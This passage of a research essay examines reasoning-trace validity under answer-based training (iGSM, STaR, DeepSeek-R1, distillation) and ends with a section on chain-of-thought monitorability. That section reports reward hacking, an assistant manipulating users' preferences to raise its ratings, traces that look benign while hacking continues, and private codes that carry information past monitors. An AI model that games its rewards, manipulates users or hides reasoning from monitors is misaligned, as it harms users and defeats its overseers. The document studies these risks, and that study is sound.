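The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak. The researchers scored coherence only when the answer was right, so the base model's 0% follows from the definition. GPT-4o tagged the errors, and its accuracy was 57.8% on a test set marked by people. Half of that set contained no errors, so a judge that always answered "no errors" would have scored 50%. The second half rests on the distinction between coherence and validity, since the researchers didn't measure validity.

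### Traces that a program can check

Judges are unnecessary when a program can compare every step with the problem. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* using iGSM, which generates artificial school word problems. A problem might state how many manatees live in each salt marsh and how many organs of each kind a manatee has, then ask for the number of organs per marsh. The generator records which quantities each calculation needs. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts.

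To pass the checker, each step must use only names already defined in the trace, draw on exactly the right quantities, and calculate correctly. The trace must also end with the quantity the question asks for.

The researchers trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch to imitate valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations. They then tested them on longer problems:

| Operations | Right answers | Share of right answers with an invalid trace |
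|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

This experiment used no outcome reward, every training trace was valid, and nothing in training rewarded concealment. Supervising the steps therefore doesn't guarantee valid steps either, at least on problems longer than those in training. Training for twice as long hardly changed the result.

At 23 operations, 750 right answers had invalid traces. Their faults were of very different kinds:

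| Fault | Traces |
|---|---|
| The checker couldn't parse the trace | 352 |
| A step used the wrong quantity, but the value was the same | 234 |
| A wrong value was later multiplied by 0 | 119 |
| Other | 45 |

Some of the unreadable traces have minor notation errors, such as a capital U where the model had defined only a lowercase u. The second group is closer to trace B. In one case, the problem said that a quantity was 7 more than the number of an owl's organs, but the model added 7 to the number of its cells. The answer was still correct because both numbers were 0. Such coincidences are common in iGSM because zeros spread through multiplication. Without the first two groups, the share of invalid traces would fall from 31.6% to about 7%, so the measured share depends a lot on how strict the check is. The checker is too lenient in one respect, since it ignores how a step combines its quantities.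 It passed some traces that led to wrong answers.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces, none of which led to a single valid trace in testing:

| Training traces | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Accuracy, exactly 15 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% |
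| Traces from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% |

The scrambled sentences had the right words and numbers in random order. A trace with 30% of its sentences scrambled was useless as a derivation, but the model did three times as well on the longest problems as a model that wrote no trace. With traces from other problems, the model did worse than with none. Asked about the bones of a shark, it wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, all ending in 0, and then correctly answered 11. That trace was neither valid nor sufficient, and the model almost certainly didn't use it.

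These models learned by imitation. *Beyond Semantics* and a related position paper apply the same kind of check in a setting closer to RLVR. Their models solve mazes after training on records of A\*, a standard search algorithm, and *Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes a program that replays each record to check whether every move was legal. *Position* (2025) reports that in models first trained on traces from the wrong mazes, outcome-based reinforcement learning raised accuracy while validity stayed very low. Those models produced almost no valid traces to begin with, so there were very few for the reward to reinforce.

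### Why the results differ

**The task** matters because rewarding answers gives a model little push to write a good trace if it can answer without one. In iGSM, models without traces solved every problem of up to four operations but only a quarter of those with 15. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) claims that the studies that found weak links between trace and answer, including the one by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, cover tasks where the chain of thought is essential. This seems wrong for many of the 40 ReasoningGym tasks, since some models answered immediately. The claim fits MATH better, and CIR rose there. It also fits the arrow-following task of Ran-Milo and colleagues, where rewarding only the answer usually produced the direct solution.

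A model that needs a trace is likely to use one, but this doesn't make the trace likely to be valid. The models trained on partly scrambled traces needed them but never wrote a valid one.

**The starting model** affects the traces that training produces. In the ReasoningGym experiments, training mostly left sufficient traces sufficient and vague traces vague. Model families also differ in how much their answers depend on the trace. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tests this by replacing a model's trace with another one and measuring how far the probability of its original answer falls. After RLVR, the average fall was 0.84 to 0.92 in runs with Qwen, 0.59 to 0.69 with Llama and 0.34 to 0.46 with Gemma, Google's family of open models. For Qwen, the fall was nearly the same after supervised fine-tuning as after RLVR.

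Comparisons between finished models are hard to interpret. *RFEval* (2026) finds that RLVR-style training can weaken the link between reasoning and answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compares deployed models and finds that reinforcement learning on reasoning is the best predictor of a strong link, although the Grok and Gemini models don't fit the pattern. Deployed models differ in size, data and much else, so neither result isolates the effect of the reward.

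**The metric** accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. CIR and SR can both rise while the steps stay wrong, as in the MATH example, so the ReasoningGym results don't contradict those of Wen and colleagues, who measured validity. Even studies of validity can seem to disagree when they divide by different totals. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used a 32B Qwen model to judge traces while they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of right answers with flawed traces stayed at about 30%. (Some of those flaws may be trivial, since the researchers found that many judge models object to things like unsimplified fractions.)

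Suppose that accuracy doubles from 40% to 80% while that share stays at 30%:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound trace | 28% | 56% |
| Right answer, flawed trace | 12% | 24% |
| Wrong answer | 60% | 20% |

In that case, training has doubled both the number of sound solutions, which raises CoT-Pass@K, and the number of right answers with flawed traces. A right answer is therefore no better evidence of sound reasoning than it was before training.

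## Whether the model's own traces are supervised data

Developers often save the traces that reached a right answer and train on them again, flawed ones included. It isn't obvious what to call this data. A program approved each answer, but no person wrote the steps, and often no person read them. Three questions help to describe any trace used in training:

1. Who wrote it?
2. Who or what selected it?
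3. What signal did the selection use?

| Trace | Writer | Selector | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solution | A person | The people who built the dataset | Their judgement of the solution |
| Model's own trace, kept for its correct answer | The model in training | A program | The answer key |
| Model's own trace, written after seeing the answer | The model, with the answer in its prompt | A program | The answer key, as a hint and then as a filter |
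| Model's own trace, kept by majority vote | The model in training | A count of the model's answers | Agreement with its other attempts |
| Trace copied from another model | The other model | The dataset's builders, often using a program | Often an answer key, sometimes none |

Only human solutions contain steps written by a person. With majority voting, only the questions come from outside the model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) survey more than 150 studies in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*. They argue that when a model generates its own training data, human curation remains but moves into whatever decides which attempts count, such as an answer key, a Python interpreter or a vote.

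### STaR and rejection sampling

The Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced in *STaR* (2022), needs a large set of questions with answers and about ten questions with written explanations. It works as follows:

1. Show the model the written examples and then a training question. The model writes a trace and an answer.
2. Keep the trace if the answer matches the key.
3. If it doesn't match, tell the model the right answer and have it write a new trace. Keep that trace if it ends in the right answer, and delete the hint from the record.
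4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on all the kept traces.
5. Repeat with the fine-tuned model until accuracy stops improving.

The model is given hints because a model that trains only on its own successes eventually stops solving new problems. Step 3 deletes the hint, so the record looks as if the model found the answer without help.

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. With written examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, the model scored 36.6%. It scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone, 68.8% after STaR without hints, and 72.5% after STaR with hints. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on the answers.

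Some of the kept traces reached the right answer through poor reasoning, since a guess among five options is right a fifth of the time. In some, the model only stated that the answer must have the property in the question, that its chosen option had this property, and that the option was therefore correct. When the sampled attempts were more varied, more of the right answers came from bad reasoning.

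Rejection sampling is the simpler version without hints. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) used it to train Google's PaLM 2 models on competition mathematics and programming problems. They sampled many solutions to each problem, discarded those that failed an automatic check, fine-tuned the original model on the rest, and repeated the process. They left out hints because, in early experiments, hints led to many more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

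The models trained on their own solutions did better than models trained on human-written ones, so human authorship doesn't guarantee better training data. When Zelikman and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rank explanations of the same answers, the crowdworkers were also 74% more likely to prefer STaR's explanations to human-written ones. The researchers attributed this partly to the difficulty of getting good explanations from people.

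### The same loss as supervised fine-tuning

Write z for a trace, a for its final answer and R for its reward. Supervised fine-tuning on human solutions minimises

loss = −average of log π(z, a | q) over the solutions in the dataset

Rejection sampling minimises

loss = −average of R · log π(z, a | q) over all the sampled attempts

R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so traces with wrong answers contribute nothing. The remaining terms equal the first formula applied to the kept traces, up to a constant factor. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) accordingly describes STaR's training as "the standard supervised fine-tuning objective".

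Neither formula depends on who wrote z. On the ticket problem, rejection sampling keeps traces A and B, so every token of both becomes a target, including the false statement in B that there are 6 people. The update would be the same if a person had written the two traces.

Zelikman and colleagues also relate their method, STaR, to the policy gradient, where failed attempts likewise drop out because their reward is 0. STaR only approximates that gradient, because it uses the model's most probable attempt at each question and makes many updates on the same saved traces.

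### Fresh samples and penalties

Online reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps producing new attempts as it trains, differs from rejection sampling in how old the attempts are and what happens to the failures.

A saved trace remains a target even after the model has changed so much that it would no longer generate that trace. In online training, each update uses recent attempts, so the data change along with the policy. The difference is one of degree, because even recent attempts can come from an earlier version of the policy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches, with one update per batch, so the policy had already been updated 15 times when it reached the last batch.

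Rejection sampling throws failures away, while GRPO gives them negative advantages. The four ticket traces show the effect on each opening:

| Opening | Push from kept traces | Push from GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4×3=12 | +1 | 0 |
| "there are 3×2=6 people" | +1 | +1 |
| 4+3=7 | 0 | −1 |

Under rejection sampling, "4+3=7" becomes less likely only because the other openings become more likely. GRPO lowers its probability directly. With fresh samples and a single question, this difference doesn't change the average direction of the update, since subtracting a baseline only reduces the noise. The difference matters more when training makes many passes over a saved set, which contains no examples of what to avoid.

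Online training also never presents the trace as a text to copy. The policy generates the trace and receives a score, and the update then changes the trace's probability. This is reinforcement learning under the background section's test, which classifies training by what the learner receives from outside, even though the gradient of a successful rollout has the same form as in supervised fine-tuning.

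### What people contributed to the steps

The abstract of *DeepSeek-R1* describes its method as "obviating the need for human-labeled reasoning trajectories". That is accurate for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, but human-written steps can enter a model's training in other ways.

Pre-training is the largest source of human-written steps. DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, with a large amount of mathematics and code. When a model predicts the next word of a worked solution in a textbook, it trains on a person's steps with the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning. This counts as self-supervised learning, but a person wrote every step. DeepSeek says that this exposure enables the base model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning can then identify and improve.

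DeepSeek tried to rule out one form of this influence by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, so it couldn't have learned from the traces of reasoning models. After reinforcement learning, the model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This is good evidence that the gains don't depend on copying o1, but it doesn't rule out copying from people, since a model specialised in mathematics has presumably seen many human solutions.

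The starting model also has to be good enough. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, which DeepSeek attributed to the models' size. But Qwen2-Math-7B, which is no larger, did improve, so what a model learned in pre-training may matter as much as its size. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2 was too weak for STaR to work even on addition.

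Prompts supply less supervision, though the amount varies. R1-Zero's prompt told the model to reason before answering but included no worked examples, while STaR's included ten. Keeping those examples in the prompt in later rounds seemed to stop the model's explanations from drifting from their style, so a few human-written examples can influence thousands of model-written explanations.

Training on written solutions before reinforcement learning can have a lasting effect on the quality of a model's steps. Uesato and colleagues trained on answers from two starting points. When they started from a model that had seen only five worked solutions, 19.8% of the trained model's right answers had a faulty trace. When they started from a model fine-tuned on human solutions, the figure was 12.1%, close to the 11.4% for the fine-tuned model itself. Training on answers therefore seems to have barely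 changed the quality of the steps learned from human solutions, although these estimates are rough.

### DeepSeek-R1's later stages

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make a more usable model, DeepSeek collected thousands of questions, had R1-Zero write several traces for each, and kept the traces that were readable and had the right answer. Human annotators then rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek gave these rewritten traces to a language model as examples for rewriting the rest, and people checked the results.

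The three questions have no simple answers for these traces. R1-Zero worked out the solutions, people and another model reworded them, and an answer check and human readers selected them. People at DeepSeek also chose the style of the reasoning, preferring first-person traces that begin by making sense of the problem and later reflect on and verify the work. DeepSeek warns that the vivid style of R1's reasoning mostly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and isn't a sign of human-like intelligence.

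Fine-tuning on these traces was the first of four stages. The table shows the scores after each stage on AIME 2024 and on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| 1. Fine-tuning on the rewritten traces | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| 2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| 3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% |
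| 4. Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8% | 83.3% |

The human-edited traces made the model much better at following instructions but left it well behind R1-Zero in mathematics. DeepSeek attributes the drop in mathematics to the dataset's small size. The second stage recovered most of the loss.

People also influenced the steps through the rewards. Besides the reward for keeping to one language, the last stage used a safety score from a model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under DeepSeek's guidelines. That model scored the whole response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness score covered only the final summary. DeepSeek-R1's steps therefore received some direct reward for their content, unlike R1-Zero's, but none of it was for sound reasoning.

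### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only selects among solutions the base model could already write, the steps come from pre-training and therefore largely from people. The steps can more reasonably be attributed to the model if reinforcement learning produces new kinds of solution.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for selection in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. The base models also assigned reasonably high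 probability to the traces the trained models generated, which suggests training had made solutions the base models could already produce more common.

As the previous section described, Wen and colleagues replied that many of the base model's late successes are lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues had partly anticipated this by reading the traces for the GSM8K questions that the base model rarely got right. They found at least one correct trace for 24 of 25 questions on GSM8K and for 5 of 6 on AIME, with one further AIME case unclear. These samples are small, but guessing is also unlikely to explain the results on code, where a program has to pass every test.

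In *Select and Improve* (2026), Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman controlled what their model knew beforehand. They gave the model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, arithmetic problems with invented symbols in place of numbers. In some problems, the model was given a starting value and a list of operations and had to find the result. In others, it was given the result instead and had to find the starting value. One can solve either kind by working forwards through the operations or backwards from the end, but forwards is easier for the first kind and backwards for the second.

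They fine-tuned copies of the model on forward solutions, backward solutions or an even mixture, always with two to five operations. All three scored about 80% on problems of that length. They then trained each copy with an answer reward on problems with six to nine operations:

| Solutions seen in fine-tuning | Accuracy on longer problems after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Forward only | about 60% |
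| Backward only | about 50% |
| Both | at least 95% |

The copy that had already been trained on both methods learned which to use for each kind of problem and got better at carrying them out. The other two never found the missing method, even though it would have earned them more reward. Here the written solutions determined which methods were available, and the answer reward determined which of those were used.

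Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran Qwen3-4B-Base alongside a version trained with GRPO and compared the two models' most likely next tokens at every position. They used the trained model's token where the two differed, which was about 4% of the time, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems, including for some simpler changes they tried.

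| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the two differ | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever the two differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

Borrowing 4% of the tokens recovered about 90% of the improvement. That 4% understates the borrowed tokens' influence, because each one changes what comes after it. The mixed responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Zhang and colleagues examined the borrowed tokens in successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. Most were ordinary words, and only about 2% were openings or words such as "Wait". Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model where to make certain choices, which a fixed rule couldn't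 imitate.

With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61% of the problems, as Yue and colleagues would predict, while the mixture solved 67.5%. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish that reinforcement learning creates new reasoning paths, because the mixture is a third system and 256 attempts can't reveal everything a model can write.

The evidence on the other side mostly concerns combining skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to make a target. After reinforcement learning alone, models could handle more numbers and build expressions with different structures than those in the training data. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making each basic step more reliable can produce long solutions that the base model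 didn't have.

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so a test with 256 attempts would almost certainly miss it. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. Whether this is a new ability depends on the definition. The base model could already write each step and had a tiny probability of producing the full solution, but nobody could have obtained that solution in practice.

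The choice of training tasks seems to matter a good deal. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed at problems that required both. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy remained near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills wasn't necessarily enough for combining them, which may explain some of these results.

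A model can't learn much from an answer reward if it lacks a method or never succeeds. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) added a few solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they took ten problems that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that it couldn't solve in 256. They fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions, then continued with GRPO. Over five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The method also adjusted the difficulty of the training problems, so the teacher's solutions may not account for all of the improvement.

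On balance, these experiments suggest that answer rewards mostly select, refine and combine methods a model already has. The combinations can be practically new, but their parts usually come from earlier training. The models all have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and results could differ for much larger models or longer training runs.

### One trace in three roles

The same text can be the model's own output at one stage of a pipeline and a supervised target at another. Suppose DeepSeek's policy writes trace B, with its 6 people, during reinforcement learning. The trace receives a reward for its correct answer, the update makes it more probable, and training does not use it again.

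For the third stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, DeepSeek took the model from the first round of reinforcement learning and sampled several responses to each of many questions. It kept only correct responses and removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. When a rule couldn't check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared the response with the reference answer. This filter would probably let trace B through if the model wrote it again. Filtering left about 600,000 reasoning traces, which DeepSeek combined with 200,000 examples of other kinds in a dataset it calls "800K Supervised Data".

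DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples. This is distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The claim about 6 people is now a training target for a model that did not generate it.

| Role of the trace | Learner | Who wrote it | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | DeepSeek's policy | The learner | A score |
| Filtered record | The next DeepSeek model | An earlier DeepSeek model | Every token, as a target |
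| Distillation target | A Qwen or Llama model | A DeepSeek model | Every token, as a target |

Distillation worked very well. DeepSeek compared it with more than 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters:

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32B | Its own reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 40.2% |
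| Qwen, 32B | Distillation | 72.6% | 94.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen, 7B | Distillation | 55.5% | 92.8% | 37.6% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | Distillation | 28.9% | 83.9% | 16.9% |
| Llama, 70B | Distillation | 70.0% | 94.5% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | All four stages | 79.8% | 97.3% | 65.9% |

The distilled 7B model did better on AIME than the 32B model that learned from its own attempts, though none of the distilled models had any reinforcement learning of its own. The comparison doesn't count the training of the much larger teacher. Still, the result fits the theory on learning from an expert, in which seeing the steps can greatly reduce how much a learner needs. It also fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation, unlike RLVR, can give a model reasoning patterns it lacked.

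### Supervised, self-generated or both

Kept traces are arguably supervised data because training uses them exactly as it uses human solutions. Each record pairs an input with a target output, and the loss is the standard one. For traces that passed an answer check, the selection also depended on something outside the model.

However, the loss is also the same for traces kept by majority vote, where no outside label exists, and for traces kept at random. The loss describes how the model learns from the traces but not where they came from. The answer key also gives little reason to call the steps supervised, since trace B passes it. Uesato and colleagues classify supervision by what people provided. They count fine-tuning on human solutions as process-based and training on the model's own traces, filtered by their answers, as outcome-based, although both use the same kind of fine-tuning.

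The traces can be called "self-generated" because the model wrote every token. Singh and colleagues call their method self-training, and Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as letting a model improve itself. But "self-generated" can suggest too much independence. The model learned to write solutions largely from human text, and most of these methods used an outside answer key to select which of its solutions to reinforce. In distillation, the learner trains on traces written by another model.

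A model's own traces can reasonably be called both "self-generated" and "supervised", because "self-generated" describes their source and "supervised" describes how they were selected or the form of training. But this description alone is too vague. It covers traces approved only by an answer check as well as traces that people rewrote line by line, and these offer very different assurance about the steps.

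A description of reasoning traces is more informative if it gives the writer, the selector and the signal separately. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish much the same details, including who wrote the traces and which selection rule and verifier they used. R1-Zero was trained with outcome supervision on traces that its own policy wrote, and a program scored them by their answers and format. The 600,000 saved traces are supervised data for any model that trains on them as fixed targets, but "supervised" here describes the training and doesn't mean that anyone approved the steps. DeepSeek reports that people checked the reasoning it generated for non-reasoning tasks such as writing, but it describes only automatic filters for the 600,000 reasoning traces.

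## Whether steps should be supervised for safety

Researchers at DeepMind (Uesato and colleagues, 2022) and OpenAI (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) argued that having people approve the steps a model learns from would make AI systems safer. But Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned that rewarding the text of a reasoning trace can make it less informative to people who read it. Some researchers have put their names to both views, including Geoffrey Irving (in the 2022 and 2025 papers) and Bowen Baker (in the 2023 and 2025 papers).

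### Outcomes that arrive too late

RLVR depends on a quick check of the final answer. No such check exists if, instead of working out a family's fare, a model recommends what fares a railway should charge for the next ten years. The result takes ten years to arrive, and even then it's hard to tell how much the fares contributed, so nobody could score millions of attempts this way. But a transport economist could read the model's forecast of passenger numbers today and judge whether it makes sense.

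Supervising steps works only if someone can split the task into parts that people can judge separately, and if parts that seem right add up to a good result. But this isn't always possible. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design. A program can measure a layout's power consumption and area, so a model can learn from those results, but judging each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge. Correct steps also don't always lead to a solution, as in the Game of 24.

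Uesato and colleagues generally recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of the outcome exists, and process feedback otherwise. By that rule, math problems with an answer key are among the weakest cases for supervising steps, although most of the experiments use them. They also expect the two kinds of feedback to differ more in other fields, where bad behaviour may improve the result. For example, manipulating users may raise the satisfaction they report.

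### Tampering with the result

Uesato and colleagues also make an argument about tampering, in which a system corrupts its own feedback to score well. In their example, an assistant trained to maximise users' total satisfaction might steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

Suppose the assistant acts three times and the user rates each action from 0 to 1. Ordinary help gets 0.6 each time. If the assistant instead uses its first action to steer the user, that action gets only 0.5, but the next two get 0.9 each.

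| First action | Its own rating | Later ratings | Credit with later ratings included | Credit from its own rating only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Steering the user | 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

Training an assistant on the total of its ratings reinforces steering the user's preferences, while training each action on its own rating favours ordinary help. Under individual ratings, the assistant could still influence the user's preferences, but it would gain nothing from doing so. Another option is to keep the total and penalise tampering whenever someone notices it. Uesato and colleagues object that this works only for tampering people can detect, and a gradual change in someone's preferences is hard to detect.

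The argument supports only feedback that doesn't depend on what follows from a step, so scoring every step isn't enough to get this benefit. The step-level version of GRPO credits each step with the scores of all later steps, so it would reinforce the steering too. Automatic step labels don't help either, because they estimate how likely a step is to lead to a good final result.

Google DeepMind has developed a training method along these lines, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). According to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), MONA removes the incentive for reward hacks that take several steps, even hacks the overseer couldn't detect. The overseer can still approve an action because of its expected long-term benefits. However, the system has no incentive to pursue a good plan whose benefits the overseer can't foresee. The method also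 depends on the overseer's judgement of each action. If the user in the example had enjoyed being steered and rated it 0.7, training on that rating alone would have reinforced the steering.

### Reasoning that people endorse

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), a summary of the work by Lightman and colleagues, argues for rewarding the reasoning itself. It says that process supervision trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse, while outcome supervision may reward a bad process that happens to produce a good result.

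The summary also reports a negative "alignment tax", the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. Here the safer method performed better, at least in mathematics, and OpenAI said it didn't know how far this would extend to other fields. The result is less relevant to training than it sounds, because it comes from choosing among finished solutions, and DeepSeek gained little from using step scores in training.

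The larger problem is that people can approve only what they see, and approving a wrong but convincing step reinforces it. Judging steps is difficult even in school mathematics, where the two raters used by Uesato and colleagues often disagreed about whether a trace contained a mistake. Uesato and colleagues also warn that a written trace may not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in its activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They consider this especially important where a model might deceive.

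An experiment by Baker and colleagues in 2025 suggests that the concern is justified. According to a summary by Puduppully and colleagues, penalising bad reasoning in the trace during reinforcement learning made the traces look benign but did not stop the reward hacking it was meant to prevent.

### The case for unrewarded traces

Korbak and colleagues start from the description of the trace as a hidden variable. They write that outcome-based training treats traces much like activations, shaping them only through their contribution to the final result. A trace may therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. In some cases, models that exploited flaws in their reward functions wrote "Let's hack" in their traces. Traces can also reveal that a test is faulty or that a model has memorised the answers.

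There are two reasons to expect reasoning traces to be informative. On hard tasks, a transformer has to write out some of its reasoning because it has a fixed number of layers. On easier tasks, it may write its reasoning out anyway. People can usually understand what it writes because pre-training teaches models to use words much as people do. But some of the reasoning can remain in the activations, so a harmless-looking trace isn't strong evidence of safety, especially on a task the model could do without writing anything.

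Rewarding a reasoning trace directly trains the model to write it partly to satisfy whatever scores it. Korbak and colleagues raise this concern about rewarding traces for being short, inoffensive or written in a particular style, as well as about rewarding valid steps.

Leaving traces unrewarded doesn't guarantee that they stay informative. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which outcome-based rewards caused language models to drift away from readable English. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, found that traces can become obscure without any training pressure against them. However, *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) reports that RLVR can improve monitorability, meaning how reliably a reader can infer something about the model's behaviour from its trace. The improvement depends strongly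 on the training data, and no part of the reward is designed to produce it.

These mixed results make sense because outcome supervision does not directly reward a model for either hiding or explaining its reasoning. Some of the models trained on puzzles ended up with almost empty traces, although the training did not penalise longer ones.

### How far the two positions conflict

In mathematics, supervising the model's actions is the same as supervising its reasoning text. Uesato and colleagues note in a footnote that this is a peculiarity of their dataset, where the only actions are reasoning steps. An agent that books train tickets also acts in the world, for example by choosing a train or making a payment. A person could rate each payment without considering what the model wrote to itself beforehand.

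The argument about tampering therefore doesn't require rewarding reasoning text, and the argument about slow outcomes mostly doesn't either. The railway model could include its passenger forecast in the report it submits, and the economist could score the forecast there, much as DeepSeekMath-V2's grader scores only the submitted proof.

Step supervision conflicts with monitoring when the aim is to make the model's private reasoning something people would endorse. Rewarding the trace for this purpose may hide some of what an unrewarded trace would have revealed. Korbak and colleagues think a small loss of monitorability might be worth accepting if process supervision greatly improved alignment, and they warn that an unconditional commitment to preserving traces could rule out useful safety methods.

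*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) tries rewarding traces for being informative, as do Anwar and colleagues, who use the mutual information between traces and outputs. This measures how much a trace reduces uncertainty about the output. Suppose a model writes honest code half the time and code that games the tests the other half. A trace that always distinguishes the two cases carries 1 bit of information about which kind of code follows, while a trace that is always the same carries none.

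Anwar and colleagues show that some mutual information is necessary for a monitor but not sufficient. A private code such as "blue blue" could carry the full bit of information and still mean nothing to a reader. They compare their reward with one that directly favours traces that let a monitor make accurate judgements. Both rewards put direct pressure on the text, so the results still depend on whether the measure captures what people need to know.

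### No direct reward still leaves an influence

Developers who leave traces unrewarded sometimes describe them as unsupervised. This is true only in the sense that the reward doesn't depend on their content. Training still changes them in several ways:

| Training | Does a reward depend on the trace's text? | Effect on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | No | Reinforces steps that raise the pass rate |
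| Preference score for the final response | No | Reinforces steps that lead to preferred responses, and may carry over the response's style |
| Preference score for the trace and response together | Yes | Also reinforces text that the scorer prefers |
| Process reward model | Yes | Reinforces steps that the scorer approves |
| Fine-tuning on edited traces | No reward is involved | Makes the edited text more probable |

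The style of a response can carry over to the trace because the same parameters usually produce both. Korbak and colleagues also describe less obvious ways that training can affect traces. If people see the traces while rating responses, the traces may affect their ratings, and a reward model trained on those ratings can pass the preference on to the model being trained. Developers may also use traces to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, which could favour certain kinds of trace over successive training runs. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies another cause, which is outcome rewards that fail to measure what the developer wants.

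Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests testing for direct reward by taking random attempts, changing only the chain of thought (CoT), and checking whether the reward changes. If it does, the reward depends on the CoT. This simple test can't detect the indirect influences, because they don't require the reward function to read the CoT.

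### What developers said in 2026

The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, recommends that developers "prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'", all else being equal. Like Korbak and colleagues, it allows that process supervision might be worth the loss of monitorability. It does not recommend publishing traces, because public scrutiny could push developers to sanitise them.

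Shah and Farquhar of Google DeepMind describe a "tentative industry consensus" that chains of thought are important. Their team has developed a framework for deciding when a developer can optimise traces without seriously threatening their readability, which suggests the team would allow such optimisation under some conditions rather than ban it. Shah and Farquhar don't say whether Google rewards the text of Gemini's traces.

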